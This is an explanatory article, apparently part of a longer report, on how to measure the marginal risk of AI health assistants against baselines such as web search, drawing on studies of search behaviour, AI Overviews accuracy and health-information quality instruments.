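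### A fixed baseline or a moving one

Search engines, assistants and access to doctors all change over time, so an evaluator also has to choose a date for the baseline. Most of the debate about this choice concerns catastrophic risks, such as an AI model helping someone build a biological weapon. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, gives arguments for both a fixed and a moving baseline.

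A fixed baseline is the world at one date, for example with the technology of 2023. Every later model is compared with the same standard, so small increases in risk show up together as one large increase. But the world also changes for reasons unrelated to AI, and a developer that keeps an old standard may fall behind competitors that don't. A moving baseline consists of the tools available when a model comes out. It measures what the new model adds to what is already available, but it can lead to what the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep", in which several models each add too little risk to cross a limit but together add a great deal. A reckless company can also shift the baseline for everyone by releasing a dangerous model.

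*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 ICML workshop paper, reviews AI developers' safety policies and finds that they use baselines inconsistently. A "pre-AI" baseline leaves out modern AI systems, while a "post-AI" baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. According to the Frontier Model Forum, for example, Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline to assess models before adding safeguards, while Microsoft, Meta and Amazon compared theirs with existing tools. The paper warns that a shift towards post-AI baselines could make each model look safe even as the total risk becomes unacceptable. It recommends that developers state which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the total risk before it gets that high.

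Medical researchers call accumulating losses of this kind "biocreep". *Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?* (Beryl and Vach, 2011) describes how a slightly inferior treatment can pass a trial and become the standard for testing the next one. After several rounds, the newest treatment may be much worse than the original. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, identifies this danger when researchers test new stents and heart valves only against the previous generation. Some of these trials had margins above 1.5, so a device could count as no worse even if bad outcomes were one and a half times as common.

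The same thing could happen with assistants. Suppose an assistant has a harm rate of 3.5% and its developer accepts any update that raises the rate by no more than 0.2 percentage points. Three updates could each pass and take the rate to 3.7%, 3.9% and then 4.1%, which is worse than the 4% rate for web search. To prevent this with migraine drugs, *A victim of its own progress* proposes basing the margin at least partly on the original trials against placebo. A developer could similarly compare every version with the same no-help and links-only results, using the same vignettes. It would have to keep those vignettes private, because a model trained on the answers would look safer than it was.

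A moving baseline can also be stricter than a fixed one. If AI summaries lowered the harm rate for web search from 4% to 3%, an assistant that stayed at 3.5% would go from preventing 5 harms per 1,000 searchers to adding 5. But the alternatives can get worse too. If a health service closed its nurse line because most callers had switched to assistants, the assistants would compare better with the remaining options even though their advice hadn't changed. A fixed baseline that included the nurse line would show the loss.

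The two kinds of baseline are useful for different decisions. Someone deciding where to look up a headache needs to know how today's assistant compares with today's search engine. A government that wants to know whether the spread of assistants since 2022 has improved people's decisions needs a baseline from before then. Researchers can no longer directly observe how people searched at that time, so they depend on old studies or on people who agree to search without AI.

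### Comparing an assistant with its competitors

Developers can also use a competitor's model as the baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks referred to this idea. For example, a company might weaken its safeguards after a competitor released an equally capable model with weaker ones. OpenAI's framework allowed this only if it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and if OpenAI announced the change and kept its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

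The argument for such a policy is that strict safeguards on one model achieve little if a dangerous user can switch to another. Williams and colleagues reply that this holds only if the user knows about the more dangerous model, can switch to it easily, and gains nothing from using both. The company also has to judge a competitor's capabilities and safeguards from incomplete information, and it has a commercial reason to conclude that the competitor is less careful.

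The argument is even weaker for accidental harm, such as the brief's example of bad health advice. A terrorist may need only one dangerous model, but bad health advice harms more people as more people receive it. Suppose two assistants have 10 million users each, and one company relaxes its safeguards to match the other's, raising its harm rate from 3.5% to 4.5%. An additional 100,000 people would be harmed, even though the company had only matched the other's rate.

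Williams and colleagues also worry that standards could fall across the whole industry. One careless company could set off a "race to the bottom", in which the others quickly lower their standards too, or standards could slip through many small steps that each look reasonable. They point out that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures by arguing that a competitor had caused more deaths.

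Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer commits the company to bringing its own models' risk down to an acceptable level whatever other developers do. The stated reason is that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. In return, Anthropic promises to acknowledge significant absolute risks, even where its own contribution to them is small. A risk report normally needs approval from only two executives, but the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it if an argument from marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead.

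Competitors matter to health advice in one way. If an assistant refuses to discuss chest pain, some users will call a doctor, but others will ask a less careful assistant. A company can fairly count the harm to the users it drives away, based on the share who turn to each alternative. That harm is a reason to give those users a useful answer, but it doesn't justify giving everyone worse answers.

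### Whether "no worse than the alternative" is good enough

The main objection to marginal risk as a standard is that it sets no limit on total harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) contrasts it with the limits other industries use. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight should be no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Some industries must also keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable", even when they already meet a limit. Ziosi and colleagues warn that inconsistent and shifting baselines can give a false sense of safety.

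The "reasonably practicable" rule shows most clearly what a comparison can miss. Suppose an assistant has a harm rate of 3.9% and web search has a rate of 4%, so the assistant passes the comparison. Suppose also that its developer could lower the assistant's rate to 3% by making it ask everyone with a severe headache how quickly the pain began. Leaving out that question would be hard to defend, even though web search is more harmful.

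Williams and colleagues give a legal example of why a comparison may not settle who is responsible. A man works at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two of them is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each owner can argue that the man would have become ill anyway, since the other mines did not protect him either. Courts in some countries would still hold every owner liable. By the same reasoning, a company that gives someone dangerous health advice might still be at fault even if that person would have found the same advice on a website.

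Supporters of comparison reply that absolute risk is often impossible to measure. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) notes that the information needed to tell which decisions were right may be incomplete, expensive or years away, and proposes measuring how a new system differs from the existing process instead. Health advice often has this problem. If someone with stomach pain stays at home and recovers, no one may ever find out whether staying at home was the right decision given what they knew.

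A fixed limit can also lead to a bad decision. Suppose a regulator bans every health tool with a harm rate above 2%, including the assistant, whose rate is 3.5%. More of its users will come to harm if they go back to web search, but fewer will if they see clinicians instead. The regulator can't tell which will happen without comparing the assistant with these alternatives and estimating what share of users would switch to each.

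A comparison can therefore inform a decision without settling it. European transport regulators have a principle, called GAMAB (a French acronym), that a new system must be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. This is a minimum, and regulators can also set a limit on risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends both judging increases in risk against appropriate base cases and setting limits with a margin of safety.

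Lee and colleagues combine the two in a safety case for an AI system that helps evaluate bids for contracts. Across 200 synthetic cases, person-AI pairs were inconsistent 0.2% less often than pairs of people. A separate argument based on a threshold supports the comparison. But consistency is only a stand-in for being right, since two evaluators can agree on the wrong bid. An assistant that always told people with Nadia's symptoms to rest in a dark room would also be consistent, but its advice would be wrong.

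### What applies to health advice

Most of this debate is about disasters that have not happened, and some of it does not apply to health advice. An AI company that withholds help with a biological weapon leaves the world about as safe as it was, but if it withholds health advice, some of the people who asked are already ill and will come to harm without it. No baseline for health advice has a harm rate of zero, and even doctors could not meet a limit of one error in a billion. Comparison with a baseline is therefore more useful for health advice than for weapons.

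Health errors are also common enough to count. Williams and colleagues explain that companies rely on relative risk partly because catastrophes are too rare to provide good data. Hundreds of millions of people ask ChatGPT about health every week, so researchers could estimate at least some absolute rates, such as how often people with warning signs of an emergency stay at home. They therefore have less reason to report only relative risk. A developer that finds a dangerous pattern can also correct the model before the pattern affects more people, which may not be possible after a catastrophe.

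The warning about small increases in risk also applies to health advice, but the increases add up differently. Models that could each start a catastrophe can add to the total risk, whereas a person with a headache does not face the combined risk of every assistant on the market. For health advice, the danger is that each new version is slightly worse than the last and that more people use it.

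## What web search itself does to health decisions

Web search also leads some people to harmful decisions, so researchers who use it as a baseline need to know how often this happens. *The Positive and Negative Influence of Search Results on People's Decisions* (Pogacar, Ghenai and colleagues, 2017) describes the case of Wei Zexi, a 21-year-old Chinese student with a rare cancer. He found a hospital through an advertisement on the search engine Baidu, and his family reportedly spent 200,000 yuan (about $31,000) there on an experimental treatment that China had not approved. The treatment didn't help, and he died in April 2016. Like the bromide poisoning, this is a single case, so it can't show how often such harm occurs.

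### Decisions before and after a search

*Assessment of Diagnosis and Triage in Validated Case Vignettes Among Nonphysicians* (Levine and Mehrotra, 2021) reports an April 2019 study in which 5,000 US adults each read one of 48 vignettes. The cases ranged from viral illnesses to heart attacks and were split equally among emergencies, those that needed a doctor within a day, those that needed one within a week, and those that needed only self-care. Participants imagined that the patient was a close relative, named three possible diagnoses, chose a level of care and rated how anxious they would be. They then looked the case up online in any way they liked, for 12 minutes on average, and answered again.

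| | Correct before | Correct after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 49.8% | 54.0% | 9.6% (478 people) | 5.4% (268 people) |
| Triage | 74.5% | 74.1% | 6.2% (311 people) | 6.6% (329 people) |

After searching, people's diagnostic accuracy was 4.2 percentage points higher (95% interval 3.1 to 5.3), counting a diagnosis as correct if any of the three guesses was right. For triage, the interval runs from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 0.6, so any average effect was small. Anxiety stayed at 3.3 on a five-point scale, and people were no more confident after searching.

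Triage matters more than diagnosis for most of these harms, because people can be wrong about the disease and still go to hospital in time. Before searching, 40% of participants given an emergency vignette named the right condition, but 87% chose the right level of care.

The 87% figure is generous because the main analysis counted some less accurate answers as correct. Doctors did not always agree on which cases were emergencies and which could wait a day, so the analysis combined these two levels, and it also combined "within a week" with self-care. A participant who read about a headache like Nadia's and planned to see a doctor the next day would have counted as correct. Even so, 13% of people with an emergency vignette chose to wait up to a week or stay at home, and 31% of those with a self-care vignette wanted a doctor within a day or an ambulance. Searching made no measurable difference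 to triage at any level of urgency.

The overall effect of searching also depends on how many people start with the right answer. About 1,275 people began with the wrong level of care, and 24% of them had the right one after searching. About 3,725 began with the right level, and 9% of them ended up with the wrong one. The two changes cancelled out because almost three times as many people were right to begin with. To break even in this group, any tool, including an assistant, would need to be about three times as likely to correct a wrong decision as to spoil a right one.

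### What the missing control group leaves uncertain

Because everyone in the study searched, we can't tell how many people would have changed their minds anyway. Measuring that would require a group that answered twice without searching.

Some participants were probably torn between two levels of care and might have chosen differently each time they were asked. If overall accuracy is stable, this would move about as many people from right to wrong as from wrong to right. The triage results fit that pattern, with 311 changes in one direction and 329 in the other. Search may have corrected or worsened hundreds of decisions, or it may have affected very few.

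Far more people's diagnoses improved than got worse, which wavering between answers would not explain on its own. Extra time to think might explain part of the improvement. If a group that reconsidered the case without searching had gained 2 points, the effect of search would be 2.2 points instead of 4.2.

Asking people for an answer before they search could also make search look less influential than it is, because they may then look for reasons to keep that answer. In Levine and Mehrotra's study, 87% kept their triage decision. Levine and Mehrotra chose this design because people usually form a view before they search, but at home nobody asks them to record it first. Pogacar and colleagues chose not to ask for beliefs in advance, because participants would then have had to admit a mistake to change their minds. A trial could separate these effects by randomly assigning some people to answer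 twice without searching and others to search before giving any answer.

The participants also spent about three times as long searching as people in other studies spent on their own symptoms, so they may have searched more carefully than usual. Accuracy varied between groups. After adjustment for other characteristics, Black participants were 9.7 percentage points less likely than white participants to choose the right level of care, and people in poor health were 16.3 percentage points more likely than those in excellent health to name the right diagnosis. A baseline measured in one population may therefore be wrong for another.

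### What happens when the results are wrong

Searches that helped and searches that misled could cancel out, leaving an average effect near zero. To find out how much the results matter, Pogacar and colleagues controlled what people saw. They asked 60 university students whether ten treatments work, including melatonin for jet lag and cinnamon for diabetes. According to systematic reviews, five do and five don't. Each student judged two treatments without help. For each of the other eight, they saw a page of ten search results, with either eight right and two wrong or the reverse. They could open any result but not search again.

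| Results shown | Correct answers | Answers opposite to the truth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 20% |
| Eight of ten right | 65% | 6% to 13% |
| Eight of ten wrong | 23% | 35% to 41% |

The remaining students answered that the evidence was inconclusive. In the last column, the lower figure in each range is for pages with a correct result at the top, and the higher is for pages where the first correct result came third. Pogacar and colleagues call the answers in this column harmful decisions, although believing that cinnamon treats diabetes does little harm unless someone acts on it.

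These figures give a rough idea of how good search results have to be. If 48% of pages were mostly right and the rest mostly wrong, students who searched would be correct as often as students with no help. But about 63% of pages would have to be mostly right for searching not to increase the number of answers opposite to the truth, because bad pages added more of these answers than good pages removed.

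Real search engines favored results saying that a treatment works. An earlier analysis that Pogacar and colleagues cite found that about 81% of the top ten results on a medical treatment reported that it helps, and only 7% that it does not. Such results are mostly right about treatments that work and mostly wrong about those that don't, so they were most likely to mislead people considering a useless remedy. None of the students shown mostly wrong results judged cinnamon's effectiveness correctly, compared with half of those shown no results, although this comparison rests on only a few dozen answers.

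Students who answered correctly opened 3.7 search results on average, compared with 3.0 for those whose answer was the opposite of the truth. Reading more may have helped, or more careful students may have read more.

### Searches that turn to serious illness

Doctors have long worried that searching the web frightens people with minor symptoms, and some governments have run "Don't Google it" campaigns. *Cyberchondria* (White and Horvitz, 2009) examined this worry using data from Microsoft's search engine and browser toolbar. It compared how often web pages linked a symptom to different causes. Brain tumours made up 26% of mentions of three possible causes of headache in the top ten search results, the same share as caffeine withdrawal, but only 3% in a random sample of 40 million web pages. About 1 in 10,000 people develop a brain tumour in a given year.

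White and Horvitz also followed 11,158 search sessions in which people had looked up a common symptom. Their software classified 5.3% as moving on to searches about a serious illness, such as from "headache" to "brain tumor treatment", and 7.4% as moving on to searches about a harmless explanation. They then checked 250 of the remaining sessions by hand and found that the software had missed many of both kinds. Their corrected estimates were about 33% for serious illnesses and 25% for harmless explanations.

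The logs could not show whether these people were frightened, curious or already worried for a good reason. In a survey of 515 Microsoft employees, 38% said a health search had made them more anxious at some point. Almost a quarter had made a doctor's appointment that they probably would not have made without reading something online, and 73% of that group learned that their worry was unjustified.

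This does not necessarily show widespread over-triage. The other 27%, about 33 people, were not reassured, and search may have got some of them to a doctor they needed. An appointment also isn't a mistake just because the doctor finds nothing wrong. Someone with chest pain may be right to get it checked even if the cause turns out to be indigestion.

Searches may escalate partly because people misread the ranking. More than three-quarters of those surveyed had at least once taken the order of the results as a guide to how likely each illness was. Search engines also use clicks to rank pages, so if worried people click on the most alarming pages, those pages may rise and alarm others.

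Levine and Mehrotra found no change in anxiety, which seems to conflict with this, and they cite an experiment in an emergency department waiting room that also found no increase. But an average can stay the same while some people become more frightened and others feel reassured. Their participants also only imagined that a family member was ill, which is less frightening than a real illness. By 2019 search engines had added health information from major medical centres, which may have made alarming results less prominent.

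### How often AI summaries appear

Google began showing AI Overviews, summaries written by its Gemini model, to US users in May 2024. Estimates of the share of health searches that produce these summaries range from about half to nearly all. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) found them on 96.4% of 3,611 health questions entered into Google in mid-September 2026. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) found them on 84% of 1,508 searches about pregnancy and baby care. Marketing firms have tested larger sets of shorter searches. BrightEdge's *Healthcare and AI Overviews* reported 89% for December 2025, while a WebFX analysis of more than 130,000 searches, described in Stacker's *AI overviews in healthcare* (2026), found 51%.

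Much of this spread probably comes from how the searches were worded. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches on all subjects in March and April 2026. Google showed summaries for 65% of the searches phrased as questions but for fewer than 10% of the others. Agnoli and colleagues took their questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's test for health chatbots, and half were longer than 31 words. So someone who types a full question is more likely to see a summary than someone who types "bad headache stiff neck".

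Many people also now read only the summary, when they would once have opened a page or two. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised field experiment in which AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38% and led to 33% more searches ending without any click.

### How accurate the summaries are

Agnoli and colleagues used an AI model to grade the summaries against physicians' lists of what a good answer to each question should and should not contain. The summaries earned 38% of the available points, scoring 54% for accuracy and 22% for completeness. They lost most points, even for accuracy, by leaving things out. For 2,065 of the questions, physicians had named a specific false or harmful claim to avoid, and 22% of the summaries made at least one such claim. One summary advised checking blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days.

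The summaries did much better on urgency. On 413 questions about whether someone needed emergency care, 94.9% of the summaries advised getting help with appropriate urgency, and about 21 did not.

The 22% figure covers only questions for which physicians had foreseen a particular mistake, and these were longer and harder than most searches, so it doesn't show how often health searches in general return harmful advice. The lists were also written for chatbot replies, which tend to be longer, so short summaries were bound to lose points for completeness. Most importantly for marginal risk, Agnoli and colleagues did not grade the ordinary results in the same way, so their study can't show whether people would have got better advice by scrolling past the summary.

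The summaries cited only 44% of the top five ordinary results and relied more on commercial health publishers and less on government and academic sites, although the differences in measured quality were small. The cited page supported an estimated 57% of the statements that had a citation. One summary told the parent of a child with a bumped head to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages advised. However, summaries with better-supported statements were no more accurate, so better citations do not necessarily make an answer safer.

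Xu and colleagues got more favourable results across all subjects. They found that 11% of claims lacked support on the cited pages, and that the cited sites were more credible than the others on the first page of results. Their searches were mostly simpler, and they used a different AI tool to check the claims, so the two error rates are not directly comparable.

Hu and colleagues compared Google's AI Overviews with its featured snippets, which are prominently displayed extracts from a single web page. When both appeared for the same search about pregnancy or baby care, they were inconsistent with each other 33% of the time, and someone who got two different answers would not know which to believe. Only 11% of the AI Overviews and 7% of the snippets included a medical safeguard, though some of the questions may not have needed one.

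### The Guardian's investigation and Google's reply

The Guardian's *Alarm at false health advice on Google AI* (January 2026) reported that a Google AI summary included advice for people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Specialists believe this is the opposite of the right advice and could increase the risk of death, according to Health Tech World's *Google's AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (2026). Another summary listed the Pap test, which screens for cervical cancer, as a test for vaginal cancer. The cancer charity Eve Appeal also noticed that repeating the same search produced different summaries.

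Google replied that the vast majority of its summaries were factual and about as accurate as featured snippets, and that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots" (Slashdot, *Google AI Overviews Put People at Risk of Harm*, 2026). But it removed some health summaries within days, including one with false information about liver tests (Gregory, *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm*, 2026). In response to a separate complaint that it played down its health warnings, Google said the summaries tell people when it is important to seek expert advice (Gregory, *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*).

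The Guardian's examples prove that dangerous summaries existed but not how common they were. Google's reply doesn't settle this either, because "the vast majority" could mean 90% or 99.9%, a large difference across billions of users. The comparison with snippets concerns marginal risk, not total harm, and outsiders can't easily check what happens to people who read either snippets or summaries. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (Menczer, 2026) points out that harm from AI health advice leaves no record outside the platform.

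### Which older findings still describe search in 2026

The decisions that Levine and Mehrotra's participants made before searching are still useful because they don't depend on how search engines worked in 2019. They suggest that most people recognise an emergency in a short, clear vignette without help, which leaves limited room for a tool to improve triage. But the figures apply only to those vignettes and that generous scoring, so researchers can't compare them with an assistant's results on harder cases.

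The results for decisions after searching are more dated, because they come from people who spent 12 minutes reading web pages. They still fairly represent people who ignore the AI summary, or who take part in a study that removes it. For people who read only the summary, searching could now improve triage, since most summaries in the September 2026 test gave appropriate advice about urgency. It could also make triage worse if a summary leaves out the one warning sign that matters. The 2019 study included no AI summaries, and the tests of summaries included no people making decisions, so neither can show which effect occurs.

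Pogacar and colleagues' main finding probably still holds, because it concerns how readily people accept what a search shows them. A wrong answer may influence someone who reads only an AI summary even more, because students in the study who saw mostly wrong results still had two correct ones on the page. But people may not fully trust summaries. In an Annenberg survey reported in EMARKETER's *AI Overviews stumble on some health queries*, 55% of respondents considered health summaries somewhat reliable and only 8% very reliable.

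White and Horvitz's figures for headaches and brain tumours come from a search engine that Microsoft has since replaced, so they can't be relied on to describe Google today. People may well still treat the first illness listed as the most likely one, and a summary that lists several causes could encourage this. But a summary can also explain that tumours are a rare cause of headaches, which a list of links may not do. It is unknown whether searching makes people more or less anxious now than it did in 2009.

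A new study therefore needs its own group of participants who use the search engine as it is on the day of the test. It also needs to record which participants saw an AI summary and whether they opened any of the pages below it.

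## Rating the quality of the information

The cheapest studies comparing search engines with assistants don't involve users. Researchers collect web pages and assistants' answers about the same illness, and experts score both with a quality instrument, a standard form for rating health information. These studies reach different conclusions about which tool is better, partly because many of the forms don't measure whether the advice is right.

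### What the instruments measure

DISCERN is a questionnaire that a British team led by Sasha Shepperd and Deborah Charnock developed in the 1990s for judging written information about treatments. An expert panel based it on material about heart attacks, endometriosis and chronic fatigue syndrome. It has 16 questions, each scored from 1 to 5, so totals run from 16 to 80. Eight concern reliability, such as whether the text makes its sources and dates clear. Seven concern treatment choices, such as whether it describes risks and what happens without treatment. The last is an overall rating. People without medical training can use DISCERN because they don't have to look anything up. Its developers say that, for the same reason, it cannot assess the accuracy of the evidence behind a text.

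The JAMA benchmark criteria come from *Assessing, controlling, and assuring the quality of medical information on the Internet* (Silberg, Lundberg and Musacchio, 1997), an editorial in the medical journal JAMA. A page earns one point each for naming its authors and their credentials (authorship), stating its sources (attribution), declaring its owner and sponsors (disclosure), and showing when it was written and last updated (currency). Even these simple checks can mislead. *The Use of Quality Benchmarking in Assessing Web Resources* describes websites that use a script to show the current date from the visitor's computer as the date of the last update.

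EQIP (Ensuring Quality Information for Patients), developed at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, gives a text a percentage score based on 20 items about content, presentation and usability. The Global Quality Score, which researchers devised for websites about bowel disease, is a single rating from 1 to 5 for how useful and well organised a text is. The Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool (PEMAT), from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, gives one percentage for how understandable a text is and another for how clearly it tells readers what to do. The second percentage is the most closely related to readers' decisions, but a text that clearly tells them to do the wrong thing also scores well.

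Readability formulas estimate how hard a text is from the length of its words and sentences. The Flesch-Kincaid Grade Level converts this into a year of US schooling:

grade = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

Health information should ideally be written at about a sixth-grade reading level. For Nadia, "Rest in a dark room until morning" has 7 words and 9 syllables, which gives grade 2. "Go to the emergency department immediately" has 6 words and 15 syllables, which gives grade 16, the end of a university degree. The dangerous advice gets the better score, although almost anyone would understand both sentences. Such short texts exaggerate the difference.

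### A right answer and a wrong page

Suppose Nadia describes her symptoms to an assistant and it replies: "A severe headache that comes on within a minute, with a stiff neck and pain from light, can mean bleeding around the brain or meningitis. Both can kill within hours if untreated. Call an ambulance now." The answer is right, but it has no author, date or sources.

Suppose a search also leads her to a page called "Living with migraine". A named neurologist wrote it, it lists its studies and the date of its last revision, and it declares that it has no sponsors. It explains several drugs, with their benefits and side effects, and suggests questions for a doctor. It also says that a sudden headache with a stiff neck is typical of migraine and needs no attention unless it lasts three days, which could kill her. A rater who followed the DISCERN form without checking the medicine might score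 the two texts like this:

| DISCERN question | Assistant's answer | Migraine page |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Are the aims clear? | 1 | 5 |
| 2. Does it achieve them? | Skipped | 5 |
| 3. Is it relevant? | 5 | 4 |
| 4. Are the sources clear? | 1 | 5 |
| 5. Are the dates clear? | 1 | 5 |
| 6. Is it balanced? | 2 | 4 |
| 7. Does it list further support? | 1 | 5 |
| 8. Does it mention uncertainty? | 2 | 4 |
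| 9. How does each treatment work? | 1 | 5 |
| 10. What are the benefits? | 1 | 5 |
| 11. What are the risks? | 1 | 5 |
| 12. What happens without treatment? | 4 | 4 |
| 13. How is quality of life affected? | 1 | 4 |
| 14. Are there other options? | 1 | 5 |
| 15. Does it support shared decisions? | 1 | 4 |
| 16. Overall rating | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 25 | 73 |

The DISCERN form tells raters to skip question 2 if the aims are unclear. On a commonly used scale, the answer's score of 25 is "very poor" and the page's 73 is "excellent". A doctor who noticed the page's mistake could cut its scores for relevance and overall quality to 1, but the total would be 67, still "excellent". On the JAMA criteria, the page scores 4 out of 4 and the answer scores 0. The assistant could raise its DISCERN score by discussing treatments and their side effects, but that would make the instruction to call an ambulance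 harder to find.

This is partly a misuse of DISCERN, which is meant for information about treatment choices, though researchers often apply it more widely. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Quality and Readability of Four AI Chatbots Answering Search-Derived Patient Questions*, acknowledge that most of the questions they put to assistants were not about treatment, which limited their DISCERN comparison. DISCERN's *Instructions* let raters leave out a question that isn't relevant.

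*Commonly cited website quality criteria are not effective* (2008) found the same weakness on real pages about breast cancer. Most of the information people were likely to encounter online was accurate, but the usual quality criteria did not identify the inaccurate pages. A page's subject was more informative, as the odds of an inaccuracy were about 16 times as high on pages that covered complementary and alternative medicine.

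### How current assistants score

Luo, Cao and Ding (2026), in *Generative AI chatbots as sources of phimosis-related consumer health information*, tested four assistants on 1 July 2026. Phimosis is a foreskin too tight to pull back, which is often normal in young boys but can need treatment later. Luo and colleagues entered 15 popular search terms, such as "phimosis cream", into each assistant once, and two urologists scored the 60 answers. The table gives the median scores.

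| Instrument | ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | Gemini (3.5 Flash) | Copilot | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DISCERN (16 to 80) | 39 | 39 | 45 | 43 |
| EQIP (0 to 100) | 55 | 55 | 75 | 75 |
| JAMA criteria (0 to 4) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Global Quality Score (1 to 5) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

The JAMA scores differ only because of attribution. Nearly all the answers from Copilot and Perplexity met that criterion, and none from ChatGPT or Gemini did. No answer met any of the other three criteria. Perplexity had one of the two highest EQIP scores but the lowest median for overall quality. However, the differences in overall quality between pairs of assistants were small enough to be due to chance. None of the answers met the study's sixth-grade reading target.

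The search terms included "paraphimosis", an urgent condition in which the foreskin is stuck behind the head of the penis. Above all, an answer about it should tell someone who has it to get help at once. None of the four scores shows whether the answers did so, and Luo and colleagues say their results do not establish accuracy or safety.

Even the labels for the scores vary. Luo and colleagues call a DISCERN score of 39 "fair", but Srinivasan, Baskaran and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Quality, Readability, and Transparency of Online and AI-Generated Information*, start that category at 41, so ChatGPT and Gemini would both drop to "poor" on their scale. *Assessing Readability and DISCERN Quality of Osteoporosis Education Materials* uses "excellent" only for scores above 70, while Luo and colleagues use it from 63.

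Assistants do better when experts rate accuracy directly. In *Comprehensive evaluation of large language models for pediatric pectus excavatum education*, chest surgeons rated five assistants' Chinese-language answers to 30 common questions about sunken chests in children. All five averaged above 4.9 out of 6 for accuracy, with Claude the highest at 5.39. So an assistant can give mostly correct answers and still get a mediocre DISCERN score. These two studies didn't score any web pages, so neither shows whether an assistant is better than a search.

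### Comparisons that favour search engines

Nelson, Beauchamp and Pace (2025), in *The Reliability Gap*, found that Google gave better information about rosacea, a skin condition that causes redness, than AI assistants did. Google averaged 3.33 out of 5 on the DISCERN questions, Bing 3.13, Gemini 2.67 and ChatGPT 3.5 2.20. All four ranked in the same order on their JAMA scores. Nelson and colleagues recommend that doctors steer patients towards ordinary search results.

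However, Nelson and colleagues mostly scored the websites that each tool listed, not the assistants' own answers. On 4 December 2024, they searched for "Rosacea" on Google and Bing, and asked the assistants to "Identify the top 20 rosacea websites". The result suggests that ChatGPT 3.5, already an old model, was bad at recommending websites, but it is weak evidence of how the model would have answered someone who asked how to treat a red face. Nelson and colleagues also conclude that the assistants had "significant limitations in accuracy", although none of the study's three instruments measures accuracy.

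*Readability, Reliability, and Quality Analysis of Internet-Based Patient Education Materials* scored assistants' own answers about Menière's disease, an inner-ear disorder that causes dizziness and hearing loss. The average DISCERN scores were 38.5 for web pages, 35.0 for Gemini and 27.5 for ChatGPT. But on the seven questions about treatment, Gemini scored 20, the web pages 15.5 and ChatGPT 15. The web pages led overall because they scored higher on the rest of the form, which includes the questions about aims, sources and dates.

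Srinivasan and colleagues found the same split for type 2 diabetes. They compared 75 websites from a December 2025 search with one patient leaflet each from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. DISCERN scores were almost equal, at 42.6 for the websites and 43.9 for the leaflets, but JAMA scores were 2.74 for the websites and 0 for the leaflets. They attribute the zeros largely to applying criteria designed for websites to AI-written text, but add that readers still lose a way to check what they are told. With only four leaflets, the study could have missed a real difference in quality.

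### Comparisons that favour assistants

*Evaluating ChatGPT's Utility in Biologic Therapy for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with Google on a newer type of treatment for lupus, a disease in which the immune system attacks the body. On average, two rheumatologists rated GPT-4o higher than Google for accuracy (5.83 versus 4.75 out of 6) and completeness (2.88 versus 1.68 out of 3).

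The two tools answered different questions. Google's questions came from its "People also ask" box, which shows related questions with short extracts from web pages. They included "What is the safest biologic for lupus?", which may have no single correct answer. GPT-4o answered questions it had produced when told to find common ones, such as "What is biologic therapy for SLE?" (SLE is the medical abbreviation for lupus). Textbook questions like this are easier to answer completely, so the difference in questions may explain some of GPT-4o's lead.

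*Assessing the Accuracy, Completeness, and Reference Quality of GPT-4 and Google* (Smick, Ayoola and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by putting the same 21 questions about cancers of the womb, cervix and ovaries to both tools. Four specialists rated each GPT-4 answer and the top page in Google's results, excluding advertisements. GPT-4 was rated correct or nearly all correct in 87% of ratings, and Google in 67%. The difference in completeness was larger, with 37% of ratings for Google's pages being "incomplete", compared with 1% for GPT-4's answers.

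Many of the questions were very specific, such as how long someone with stage IC1 ovarian cancer will live. One reviewer wrote that a Google page was technically correct but did not answer the question. A general page about ovarian cancer will look incomplete beside an answer written for one stage of the disease. Answering the specific question is a real advantage of assistants, but a patient could reduce that advantage by opening a second page.

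Smick and colleagues also scored the sources, mainly by type. They put commercial sites such as WebMD in the bottom tier, government sites and charities in the middle, and peer-reviewed sources at the top. GPT-4 did better on this measure too, but a correct explanation on WebMD would have ranked below an outdated journal article.

### Yes-or-no questions with known answers

In *Evaluating search engines and large language models for answering health questions*, Fernández-Pichel, Pichel and Losada (2025) asked four search engines and seven language models 150 questions with known yes-or-no answers, such as whether dexamethasone is a good treatment for croup. Because the answers were known, the researchers didn't need an instrument for rating quality. The search engines answered correctly 50% to 70% of the time, and the models about 80%.

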